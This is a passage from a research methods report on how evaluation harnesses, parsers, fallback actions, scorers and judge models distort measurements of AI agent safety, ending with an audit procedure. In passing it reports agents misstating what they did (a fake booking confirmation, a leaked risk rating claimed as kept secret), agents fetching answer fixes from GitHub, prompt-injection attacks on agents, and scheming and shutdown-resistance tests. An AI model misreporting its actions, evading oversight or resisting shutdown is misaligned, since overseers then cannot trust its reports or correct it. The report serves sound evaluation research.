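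The largest correction between February and October was to BBQ, where the gap between multiple-choice and open-answer scores fell from 16.2 points to 4.8. The open-answer score did not change, and neither did the multiple-choice score on questions with a clear answer, so the whole correction must come from the ambiguous multiple-choice questions. The implied score on those rises from about 76% to about 97%, most likely because the earlier scoring had marked many correct "unknown" answers as wrong. Excluding the misrouted Gemini answers also changed the main sycophancy finding. In February all three harnesses seemed to reduce sycophancy on average, but now only the critic does so by a statistically significant amount.

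### Claude's part in building the pipeline

Gringras built most of the evaluation software with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models it tests. Prompts, retry rules and parsing rules developed with one model may suit that model better than others. Excluding Opus reduces the drop with map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, which is still clearly significant, but the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. Opus's score also fell 15.5 points with map-reduce, more than any other model's, which simple favouritism would not produce. Subtler advantages could still have contributed to its high score with direct calls, and ruling them out would require a replication with software built another way. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions.

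Each harness was a single implementation with its own internal prompts, so the results apply to these programs and not to every critic or map-reduce system. The ReAct harness could not search the web or run code, so its small effect may not carry over to agents that can.

The benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals, mostly in single answers to short questions. Gringras did not test scheming, sabotage or help with weapons, and the figure of 5 to 20 points can't be applied to them, since most tests of scheming don't use multiple choice. But scheming tests often rely on judge models and on harnesses that pass information between calls. They usually lack an answer key, which makes a missing piece of the prompt or a misreading by the judge harder to notice than in Gringras's study.

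## Parsing, fallback actions and scoring

In one of Gringras's side tests, a parser mistook the word "I" for a multiple-choice answer and recorded a choice the model had not made. A stricter parser would have reported no valid choice, and the harness would then have had to ask again, substitute an answer or drop the reply. Each option can change the measured rate of a behaviour, especially for models that often break the required format.

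### What a fallback action does to a rate

Let f be the share of outputs that fail to parse, p the rate of a behaviour among the outputs that parse, and d the share of fallback actions that count as that behaviour. The study then records

recorded rate = (1 − f) × p + f × d

Suppose the model playing Bo attacks in 5% of its readable turns (p) and 20% of its outputs fail to parse (f). If the harness substitutes an attack for each failed output (d = 1), the recorded attack rate is 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%. If it substitutes waiting (d = 0), the recorded rate is 4%. The error is f × (d − p), which is zero only if every output parses or the fallback's attack rate equals the model's own.

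A second model might also attack in 5% of its readable turns but produce unparseable output in only 2% of all turns. The choice of fallback action would then determine which model looks more violent.

| Fallback action | Recorded attacks, 2% of outputs fail | Recorded attacks, 20% of outputs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 6.9% | 24.0% |
| Gather, share or attack at random | 5.6% | 10.7% |
| Wait | 4.9% | 4.0% |

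Readers who know f and d can recover p, since p = (recorded rate − f × d) / (1 − f). They can rarely do this, because most of the simulation papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed did not report f. The correction is also only approximate in a game with many rounds, because a substituted attack can provoke a real one in the next round, which raises p itself. When failures are as rare as in the naming game, no fallback rule can directly change a rate by more than 0.4 percentage points.

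### Dropping failed outputs

Dropping the unreadable outputs leaves p, which is correct only if the model attacks at the same rate in those outputs as in the readable ones. Bo's model may write long, agitated messages when it is about to attack, and those messages may break the format. If half of the unreadable outputs described an attack, the true rate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, but the study would report 5%. Retrying until the model gives a valid answer has much the same effect, because it replaces each failed output with a readable one.

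Researchers who can't interpret the failed outputs can still put limits on the true attack rate. It is 4% if none of those outputs was an attack and 24% if all of them were. The "wait" and "attack" fallbacks produce the same two rates, so in a single-turn test, researchers can find both limits by scoring the existing data under each rule, without calling the model again.

Exclusion is often still the most sensible choice. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how often malicious instructions hidden in an agent's working material succeeded. They excluded empty responses, provider errors and unreadable verdicts from the judge model, so that an outage would not be counted as a safe refusal. They warn that the excluded runs are probably not a random sample.

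Readers can sometimes use published counts to calculate how much excluded runs could change a result. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes, which excluded runs that hit a length limit. On one set of tasks, an unnamed Model A was fully safe in 26 of the 56 remaining runs (46%) and Model C in 19 of 52 (37%). If all 60 runs had been counted, the figure could have been anywhere from 43% to 50% for A and from 32% to 45% for C. The order would reverse only if all eight of C's missing runs were safe and all four of A's were unsafe. With samples this small, chance is a bigger concern than the exclusions.

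### A design that limits the damage

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a price-negotiation test in which a failure to generate the simulated counterpart's message can do little harm. The agent under test bargains with a simulated buyer or seller. A fixed program decides whether this counterpart accepts, walks away or makes an offer, and at what price. A language model then puts the decision into words. If that model returned nothing usable and the harness inserted a stock sentence, the counterpart's decision and price would stay the same.

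The counterpart's wording could still affect results indirectly, because the agent reads it. All 13 language models in the study struck slightly worse bargains when the counterpart's messages contained informative cues about its attitude. The loss ranged from 0.9% to 6.3% of the gap between the highest price the buyer would pay and the lowest the seller would take. A stock sentence would remove such cues, so frequent failures might shift a result by a few percentage points, while occasional ones would have little effect. TERMS-Bench reports the tested agent's own mistakes separately from the economic results, as the share of negotiations with an invalid action or another serious violation.

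### Decisions that belong to the harness

In some benchmarks, the harness makes nearly all the decisions that matter, not just the choice of fallback actions. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this when they audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The agent must download several pages of trade records from a simulated service, retry after temporary faults, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records with a description and a log. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

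The scores were so close because the harness fetched every page, retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and the summary rows, and submitted the result. The model did little more than choose a query and decide when to stop.

Separately, the scorer never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. It checked the format, whether the number of rows matched the agent's own description, and whether the log mentioned retries. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy description and log scored 0.648, while correct records with a contradictory description lost 0.398.

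Zhang and colleagues handed all five decisions to the model: fetching pages, retrying, removing duplicates, dropping summary rows and submitting. They also wrote a new scorer. A program generates the records from a random seed, so the researchers know the correct set exactly and can calculate

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of the correct records that the agent submitted. Duplicates and summary rows count as errors.

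To separate the effects of the two changes, the team ran seven models on a task with duplicated records, five times in each harness, and scored every run with both the old and new scorers. In the original harness, all seven models submitted identical files, which scored 0.987 with the old scorer and 1.000 with the new one, so better scoring alone did not distinguish the models. Their results differed in the new harness, where the models made the decisions.

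| Model, making all five decisions | Old scorer | Comparison with correct records (F₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The old scorer would have placed GPT-5 well below Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both submitted perfect records. It also gave Llama more than half the marks for submissions that contained nothing correct.

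A model that makes every decision also has to write out each record, which takes about 54 tokens. On a task with 750 records, an output limit of 6,000 tokens leaves room for about 111 of them, so F₁ cannot exceed 0.26 however well the model decides. The team excluded that task from its main results. Llama's score of zero is also a poor measure of its decisions, because Llama fetched about 83% of the records in an intermediate harness that handled the paging and the final file.

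GPT-4o's low score came from failed page requests, not duplicates. In a follow-up of 30 runs, it always began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. In 14 runs it eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16 it kept requesting page 0 and then submitted an empty file. Repeating the request was reasonable, because the service's error message misleadingly carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault.

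The old scorer produced a false positive in the team's preregistered experiment. The researchers had predicted that steadily worsening faults would harm agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. With the old scorer, GPT-5 scored 0.011 worse under worsening faults, enough to confirm the prediction under the registered rule. But the records GPT-5 submitted were equally accurate in both conditions.

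Scorers this weak seem uncommon. Zhang and colleagues classified the scorers of nine benchmarks, some only by reading the code, and ComtradeBench's was the only one that relied purely on format and self-reports. The choice of harness may also affect results. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that comes with four harnesses, switching harnesses changed a model's result by up to 4 tasks out of 15. Noise may account for much of that difference, because rerunning one combination of model and harness unchanged moved its result by 2 tasks.

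### Incapacity that passes for safety

The τ-bench scorer compares the final state of a database with the correct state, which makes it easy to detect work that an agent claims but didn't do. But 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench require no change to the database and no particular answer, so an agent that does nothing passes them. This adds only about 4 percentage points to an idle agent's score on a capability test, but the same agent can get full marks on a safety test that checks, for example, whether it leaks a password by email.

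The Singaporean and Korean institutes designed their data-leak test with this problem in mind. Three models did 12 routine jobs, such as onboarding employees or handling a refund, that required files containing passwords, health details or internal notes. For each job, the institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria covering correctness and safety. A safety criterion applied only if the agent had reached the relevant step. For example, if the agent never sent an email, the judge model was supposed to mark the criterion about the email's contents "NA". The institutes published the share of NA marks next to the safety score.

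That share reached 19.1% for Model C on the Korean tasks in the Korean institute's pipeline. How these marks are counted affects how Model C compares with Model A, which had far fewer of them.

| Treatment of "NA" criteria | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, as in the published score | 83.8% | 80.2% |
| Counted as safe | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Counted as unsafe | 80.0% | 64.9% |

If the institutes had counted every case without a leak as a success, the two models would have looked equally safe. Excluding the "NA" criteria is better but still inflates a weak agent's score, because the score covers only the steps the agent reached.

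Judge models can score an agent as safe when it never encountered the risk being tested. In one run, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove sensitive data, but it read only the titles and never opened the text that contained the data. The judge credited the agent with handling the data safely and described its failure to open the issues as an "effective protective measure". The human reviewer marked the criterion "NA".

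An agent may also miss the risky step because of the simulated user's behaviour. A language model played the user in these tests, and in one flight-booking run it said it would make the booking itself. In another, the agent reported that it could not verify a reservation, and the simulated user supplied invented flight details, which the agent then relied on. Baek and colleagues reduced such behaviour by giving the simulated user more information about the task.

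*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect across languages. On tasks about leaking sensitive information, one model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canadian researchers examined the runs and concluded that the agents were less able to follow malicious instructions and operate the tools in Farsi, not more careful. They expect safety in Farsi to get worse as models become more capable in the language.

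The exercise's rules scored incapacity inconsistently. An agent passed if it failed to carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a file, but was marked unsafe if it failed to carry out a harmless request because it could not operate the tools. A model that used tools poorly could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on the mix of tasks, which makes its overall pass rate hard to interpret.

### Lessons from the institutes' joint exercises

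That exercise, which also supplied the first section's figures on environment faults, was the third by an international network of AI safety institutes. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results of the maths test that inspired Gringras's study, run on Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy, while the final figures for Britain and the United States were 94.8% and 96.4%. After the three institutes compared code and logs and aligned their parsing and token limits, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. This 6.3-point correction was about four times the largest remaining gap between the institutes.

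The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* summarizes the third exercise, which focused on agents. Two models attempted tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in nine languages, and two other models judged the transcripts. On average, one judge disagreed with human annotators on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, though both were stricter in Mandarin.

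Some of the disagreement came from the judges' instructions. A judge first had to decide whether a task was malicious, although the researchers already knew. The judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, a mistake that could easily distort their verdicts on the agent. The French team therefore wrote a version of the instructions without this question. Human annotators could mark a run "NA" when a technical failure prevented assessment, but the judges had no such option. The published disagreement rates exclude the runs that people marked "NA", so they omit cases in which a judge had to pass or fail an agent without adequate evidence.

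Judges did much better in the later data-leak test, where they agreed with people on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. One likely reason is that the questions were narrow and factual, such as whether an email contained an API key. The tasks and judge models also differed, which may explain part of the improvement. Small error rates can still add up when a run has many criteria. In Singapore's sample, people and the judge disagreed on only 3 of 408 criteria, but those disagreements left 8% of runs in dispute.

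In that test, the two institutes used the same tasks, models and scoring criteria but built their pipelines separately. On Singapore's tasks, Model B was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs in one pipeline and 35% in the other. Nearly all of the difference was in correctness, because Model B was fully safe in 60 of 60 runs in Singapore's pipeline and 59 of 60 in Korea's.

In the third exercise, the institutes also ran two open models, E and F, on two hacking benchmarks under varied settings. Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark. Doubling the limit hardly raised the success rate; Model E had mostly been repeating itself. Model F usually gave up long before it reached the limit.

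Temperature mattered for only one of the two models, and the publications are inconsistent about which one. The charts and statistical analysis in the full report show that Model E got worse at high temperatures. Its average score on the easier benchmark fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. The report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both name Model F. The detailed results are more likely to be right, and someone probably swapped the labels when summarizing them.

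Some of the failures had little to do with ability. The prompt for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Model F also called nonexistent tools in 33% of its attempts, compared with 2% for Model E. Seah and colleagues describe these calls as hallucinations, but the tool Model F called most often was named "unknown". That could be a label the software gives to calls it can't read, in which case many of the supposed hallucinations would be ordinary parse failures.

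### Transcripts and final states

A scorer can judge an agent by its transcript or by the final state of its environment. These methods can give different verdicts because agents sometimes misreport their actions. In one of the flight bookings, an agent clicked the "Pay" button, claimed to see a confirmation that never appeared, and added two flights to the user's calendar. A judge that trusted the agent's account would have recorded a successful booking, even though a program that checked for a reservation would have found none.

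Checking the final state can miss harm that leaves no trace in the files or the database. An agent in the refund task noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk rating, included the rating in its reply to the customer, and then reported that it had kept the rating secret. The refund database would not have shown the leak, so the judge had to read the message itself and give it more weight than the agent's report about it.

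*HarnessRisk* combines both kinds of evidence. Its judge model, GPT-5.4, receives the transcript and a record of changes to files, memory and simulated services, and is told to prioritize observed changes over the agent's claims. To check the judge, Bai and colleagues compared its labels for 360 runs with those of programs that tested for specific outcomes. The labels matched in 92.5% of runs on whether the agent had completed its task and in 89.7% on whether the attack had succeeded, which leaves about 37 runs with conflicting labels for the attack. The program's label isn't necessarily correct in these runs, because the program can detect only the effects it was written to test for.

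An error rate of this size matters for close comparisons. In one harness, attacks succeeded in 65.6% of runs against Kimi K2.6 and 65.4% against DeepSeek V4 Pro, a difference too small to show which model is safer. But attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% in Nanobot, and judging errors are very unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points. The harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and memory, so this comparison can't show what caused the gap. A low rate of successful attacks can also mean that an agent never reached the relevant tool. Lack of capability is an unlikely explanation here, though, because GLM-5.2 completed its ordinary task in 92.9% of the Nanobot runs.

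## How to audit an agent experiment

An audit should begin with the checks that need no new model calls, because a mistyped constant in the memory code can make every later check a waste of money. The procedure below starts with the stored logs and ends with rerunning the experiment in another harness. The example is the island game from the opening section, in which four agents gather, share or attack over 30 rounds. Suppose ten runs per condition gave an attack rate of 20% with scarce food and 12% with plentiful food, and the team wants to report that scarcity makes agents violent.

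How thorough the audit must be depends on the claim. Ye and colleagues, who tested the persona layouts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, propose an audit taxonomy called TRAILS that distinguishes three levels. An exploratory probe only suggests a pattern worth studying, so researchers need only show that the pattern does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. A claim about a mechanism, such as "scarcity makes agents violent", also needs checks on personas, memory, interaction rules, environment and measurement. A claim meant to guide policy needs the strongest audit, because readers may mistake simulated effects for predictions. Ye and colleagues also ask for more evidence when a simulation is open-ended or its subject is high-stakes, such as public health.

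### Reading prompts and counting failures

The team starts by printing the exact text the model received before each attack, next to the raw reply and the action the harness recorded. Reading the prompt template in the code isn't enough, because the harness fills it in differently every turn. In Bo's prompt for round 12, the team would see that Cal's gift is missing. It might also find that somebody had added a sentence about surviving no matter what to only the scarce version, in which case the team has to restart the experiment.

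This check is possible only if the harness saved the text. Ye and colleagues stored the full prompt, the raw reply and the parsing result for every decision in their games. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends tracking the inputs, execution and outputs of every run and notes that safety-relevant behaviour often appears in an agent's reasoning before it affects any action.

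Reading a few pilot runs can catch errors that would otherwise waste a full experiment. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found a major bug in one of its harnesses only after finishing that agent's evaluations. Liu and Han (2026) compared harnesses on programming tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?* In early runs with web access, they found that agents had fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials. They discarded those runs and cut off network access.

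The conversation alone can mislead a reader. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four models as assistants in a simulated bank. An exploratory analysis found that in 26% of rule violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just carried out. Anyone who read only the messages would have recorded these cases as correct refusals.

Next, the team counts truncated prompts, parse failures, retries and fallback actions for each model and condition. An overall parse-failure rate of 5.5% could be the average of 2% with plentiful food and 9% with scarce food. If the harness replaced each failed reply with a random action, a third of the replacements would be attacks. The formula in the section on parsing would then give attack rates among readable replies of 18.7% with scarce food and 11.6% with plentiful food, so the fallbacks would explain about 1 point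 of the 8-point difference in attack rates between the conditions.

Such counts can also explain a puzzling score. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the OpenCode harness than in two others. The lower scores were associated with replies that hit the output limit, which OpenCode did not continue. Harnesses can handle errors differently even on the same benchmark. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, Zhang and colleagues found that one harness ends the whole episode after a malformed tool call and another does not.

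A judge model can search long logs for broken tools. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes instructions for rating each transcript from 0 (no sign of access problems) to 3 (problems that made the agent fail). A single timeout is enough for a 2, even if the agent worked around it, so a high count of 2s proves little by itself, but the team can use those ratings to choose which transcripts to read.

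### Agents with known scores

The team can test the harness and the scorer by replacing the language model with simple scripts whose correct scores it knows. On the island, a script that always gathers should have an attack rate of 0%, and one that always attacks should have a rate of 100%. Another script could reply, "I won't attack Cal, I'd rather gather." The crude parser from the opening section would record this as an attack, so the team would find the fault in seconds.

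An idle agent sends empty replies. If the harness replaces these with random actions, the agent will appear to attack in a third of its turns. An agent that chooses at random will also attack a third of the time, compared with 20% for the model. Anything that made the model's choices more random when food was scarce would therefore push its attack rate towards 33%, even without any hostility.

These programs have exposed faults in well-known benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, far more than on the retail tasks described earlier. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a summarising task in which an agent read a chapter and stopped without writing a summary. The harness gave the empty file a perfect score, although the harness's own validity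 check had rejected the file.

*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark built from behavioural experiments, ran a random agent ten times on each task. After the first such test, it tightened two measures, dropped a third and replaced a fourth because random key presses passed them too easily.

Scripts should also include near misses. Zhang and colleagues replayed a successful τ-bench run through the official scorer and got full marks. When they corrupted one database entry while keeping its format, the score correctly fell to zero. Huyut tested the bank's scorer with 22 such checks on hand-written action records.

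A scripted agent can test the environment too, by making a change and reading it back. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark whose harness returns a success message when an agent tries to change a patient record but leaves the record unchanged. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but the agent's prompt does not. An agent that checked its work would find the record unchanged and might reasonably try again.

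### Writing down every choice

Before running any variants, the team needs a list of the choices it made, including those it made without noticing. Downes and colleagues designed their checklist, ODD+LLM, for this purpose. It extends ODD, a standard format for describing simulations of interacting agents, with sections on the agents' architecture, their personas, the model settings, each model call and the validation. The section on model calls has seven items for building the prompt and five for handling the output. The table gives the island game's entry for each item and the number of reviewed papers that fully specified it, excluding papers where the item did not apply or could not be checked.

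| Item | Island game | Papers that fully specified it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Rules and format instruction, printed in full | 13 of 22 |
| Turning data into text | Food as a number, past events as sentences | 11 of 22 |
| Order and placement | Rules and persona in the system prompt, the rest in the user's message | 2 of 22 |
| History included | Last eight rounds | 12 of 28 |
| Truncation rule | Drop whole rounds, oldest first | 11 of 27 |
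| Token budget and drop order | 6,000 tokens, memories go first, rules never | 0 of 28 |
| Presentation of actions | Gather, share, attack, always in that order | 15 of 21 |
| Parser | First action word in the reply | 3 of 28 |
| What counts as valid | Any of the three action words | 3 of 28 |
| Retries | None | 0 of 27 |
| Action after failure, and what others see | Random action, which neighbours see as Bo's choice | 0 of 26 |
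| Failure rate | 2% with plentiful food, 9% with scarce food | 0 of 27 |

In this form, the parser and the fallback rule look like obvious weaknesses. Downes and colleagues report that documenting their own study took one configuration file and a results section. The checklist is mainly meant to help other researchers rebuild an experiment, but they have not yet tested whether it does.

### How many runs a comparison needs

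The remaining checks need new runs. If each run has a yes-or-no outcome, the number needed per condition is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 corresponds to 5% significance and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size). To distinguish 20% from 35%, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 135 runs per condition. With 20 runs per condition, the same test would detect the difference less than one time in five. Even if both conditions came out at exactly 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 25 points either way, so 20 runs cannot rule out a 15-point shift.

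An island run produces an attack rate, not a yes or no. The required number then depends on how much that rate varies between runs:

n = 15.7 × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. If s is 10 points, an 8-point difference takes about 25 runs per condition. The team had only ten, so the confidence interval for its original result runs from about −1 to 17 points. It should run 25 fresh games per condition. If it only topped up the old sample after seeing a near miss, a false positive would become more likely.

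Published comparisons of harnesses often use too few tasks to distinguish a real difference from chance. Gertler and colleagues cite a "sixfold difference" on a mobile-programming benchmark, where the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. With 50 tasks, those scores are one success and six, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. According to Liu and Han, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 12-point difference between harnesses only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks detects a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

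### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers preregister a study by recording their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before collecting data, which stops them from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Huyut stored the plan's hash, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. Under the plan, the study would go ahead only if a pilot produced enough readable replies.

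The bank's first pilot was too easy, with correct results in at least 97.3% of cases in every harness. Huyut made the tasks harder by lengthening the policy manual, giving calendar dates instead of day counts and adding a second customer message. The hypotheses, models, harnesses and measures stayed the same. The changes applied equally to all harnesses, so no harness gained an obvious advantage.

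Preregistration also makes failed predictions visible. Huyut expected that a reviewer, a second copy of the model that checks each action, would reduce violations but also block more permitted requests. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%, but wrongful refusals hardly changed. Preregistration does not correct a faulty measure. In ComtradeBench, results from a faulty scorer appeared to confirm a preregistered hypothesis, but a comparison with the correct records did not support it.

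For the island experiment, the team might write in its plan that the claim still holds after a change if scarcity raises the attack rate by at least 4 points. Without such a threshold, the team could later call any remaining effect robust or negligible.

### Removing the supposed motive

If hunger causes the attacks, they should become rarer when agents aren't hungry. The plentiful condition is a poor test because it may also change the wording of the prompt and, as in the opening section, how much history agents keep. A better control keeps the scarce island and its wording but gives every agent a private store of food that will last all 30 rounds. If the attack rate stays near 20%, something other than hunger is responsible, perhaps the word "famine" in the rules. If it falls to about 12%, the result supports the hunger explanation, provided the agents' prompts contained as much history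 as before.

The team could also remove the benefit of attacking. If the prompt tells Bo that Cal has no food left and Bo attacks anyway, Bo is probably not after food. Google DeepMind's shutdown request after the task ended was a control of this kind because it removed the unfinished work that might have motivated resistance.

### Changing one choice, then several

The team can choose what to vary from the checklist. In the island experiment, they might test two options each for memory length, persona layout, rule wording, action order, the parser and the fallback rule. Changing these one at a time in small batches will reveal any choice with an effect as large as that of the bulleted persona in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

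TRAILS helps a team notice what it has left out. It lists eight kinds of design choice, including the model, memory, interaction rules and population, and five kinds of presentation choice, such as format, wording and the order of instructions. No study can test them all, so Ye and colleagues suggest prioritising choices that bear on the claimed mechanism, trying a wide enough range of options for each, and using several model families before generalising about "LLM agents". The taxonomy omits parsing and fallback rules, so the ODD+LLM items are a useful supplement.

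The results then go on an audit card with one of four verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. The verdict depends on whether a choice is relevant to the claim. Suppose scarcity increases attacks only when agents have an eight-round memory. The result is implementation-sensitive if the claim is about hunger in general, because memory length is then an implementation detail, but scope-limited if the claim is about forgetful agents. A team could abuse this by declaring a choice relevant after finding that the result depends on it, so the card requires the team to classify each choice before seeing results.

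An audit can also be wrong. Ye and colleagues' later paper contradicted two of the entries on their own card, both about the simulated social network.

Testing one change at a time misses effects that appear only in combination, such as the combined effect of the prompt passage and the threat of deletion in the scheming tests by Hopman and colleagues. A multiverse analysis can reveal such effects because it repeats a study under many defensible combinations of choices and reports how the result varies. Six choices with two options each give 64 combinations, but the team can pick each run's combination at random. Every run then provides information about all six choices, so the team doesn't need a large sample for each combination.

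With 192 runs, half of them with scarce food, each pairing of a food condition with one option of a choice would get about 48 runs. That is about enough to detect a choice that eliminates the whole 8-point effect. Testing one change at a time with the same precision would take 48 runs in each food condition for each of seven versions of the game, or 672 in total. Detecting a choice that halves the effect would take four times as many runs in either design.

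### Estimating twelve effects at once

In a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down. They varied 12 factors independently, in random combinations, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

Six factors were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that weighs consequences: a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and people's wishes, a threat to the AI, human oversight, whether the action would work, and whether the model's reasoning was private. The other six were three kinds of instruction (against misaligned behaviour, about acting independently, and about how to reason), irrelevant filler text, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

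They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here b is the starting tendency of a given model in a given environment, and each c is the shift caused by the value of one factor, F. The shifts act on the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Doubling the odds moves a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 5% counts for much more than one from 50% to 54%, though both are 4 percentage points. On the island, the rise from 12% to 20% multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1.8.

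Strategic factors explained slightly more than half of what the 12 factors could explain together, and the share was between 30% and 70% for most models. Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence had the largest effects. Whether the action would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that prominent parts of the story influence models more than consequences do, but they also described the action's chance of working more subtly than the threats and conflicts.

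The role of strategic factors showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Sensitivity to goal conflict tended to grow, but one of the largest effects may be harmless. In a scenario about buying computer chips, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent email, and the scoring counted these requests as unsanctioned.

The random tuning described in the first section reduced the risk of circular analysis. But the team still adjusted its environments until models misbehaved, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use.

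The equation also adds up separate effects and has no term for combined effects. In Hopman's tests, the passage alone and the threat alone each gave a scheming rate of 3%. If the rate with neither was 1%, the equation would predict about 9% with both, far below the observed 59%. A team that suspects a combined effect should add a term for it. The same approach can separate a cue from a motive. On the island, the team would vary the word "famine" and the agents' food stores independently and estimate the effect of each.

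### Repeating the experiment in a second harness

All these variants may share a flaw in the original code, so the last check is to run the game in a harness that somebody else built, ideally one that people use for real work. The team could offer "gather", "share" and "attack" as tools in OpenCode, which would replace the team's parser, retry rules and memory management all at once. If the result changes, the team won't know which replacement was responsible, but it will know that the claim doesn't hold for the model in general.

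Zhang and colleagues, whose nine-cell comparison on programming tasks appears in the first section, say the smallest useful design has two models and two harnesses. The tasks, environment, scoring and stopping rules must stay the same. Liu and Han add that researchers should rerun the original harness unchanged. On their hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness.

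That finding makes some figures harder to interpret. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a Qwen model succeeded in one harness and failed in the other on 134 of 570 cases. Of these, 75 were successes in one harness and 59 in the other, so comparing average success rates would hide most of the disagreement. Without a rerun, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement the harness caused.

### Model traits and harness effects

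A second harness is more likely to change the result when less of an agent's behaviour comes from the model. In the programming comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* found the opposite, with a model-to-harness ratio of 5.2, but that is a ratio of standard deviations. On the same scale, the 7.8 from Zhang and colleagues would be about 2.8. The Harbor statistical model also assumes that each harness has the same effect on all models, so a harness that helped one model and hurt another equally would appear to have no effect.

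Liu and Han's results suggest that the choice of harness usually has a small effect on scores but sometimes a large one. No harness was consistently best across seven models, and most of the differences they could measure precisely were under 5 points. But OpenCode, which lowered Qwen3.8-27B's scores, beat another harness by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han also cite a benchmark on which scores ranged over 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness, but only 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model. Comparing twelve items instead of five would usually widen the range, but only by a factor of about 1.4, and here it was 3.4 times as wide.

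The strongest evidence for stable differences between models comes from Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They analysed 27,803 recorded runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses and measured 318 features of how agents act and write, such as how often they state a plan. They subtracted the estimated average effects of the task and the harness from each feature. They kept a feature only if it was stable across a model's runs on the same type of task, differed between models in similar ways on different types of task, and still varied enough between models.

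Of the 318 features, 79 passed. They formed six traits, which Zhao and colleagues call planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful models, and GPT-5.1 was the least. This is good evidence that models have their own working styles, but it isn't evidence about safety, because none of the traits concerns harm or deception. Even "responsible" mostly reflects the use of words such as "we", "you" and "please".

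The traits are also averages over many runs. A feature could pass even if differences between models made up only 10% of the variance left after the adjustment. Subtracting a harness's average effect does not remove its effects on particular models. The three tests checked whether differences between models held across tasks, but not across harnesses.

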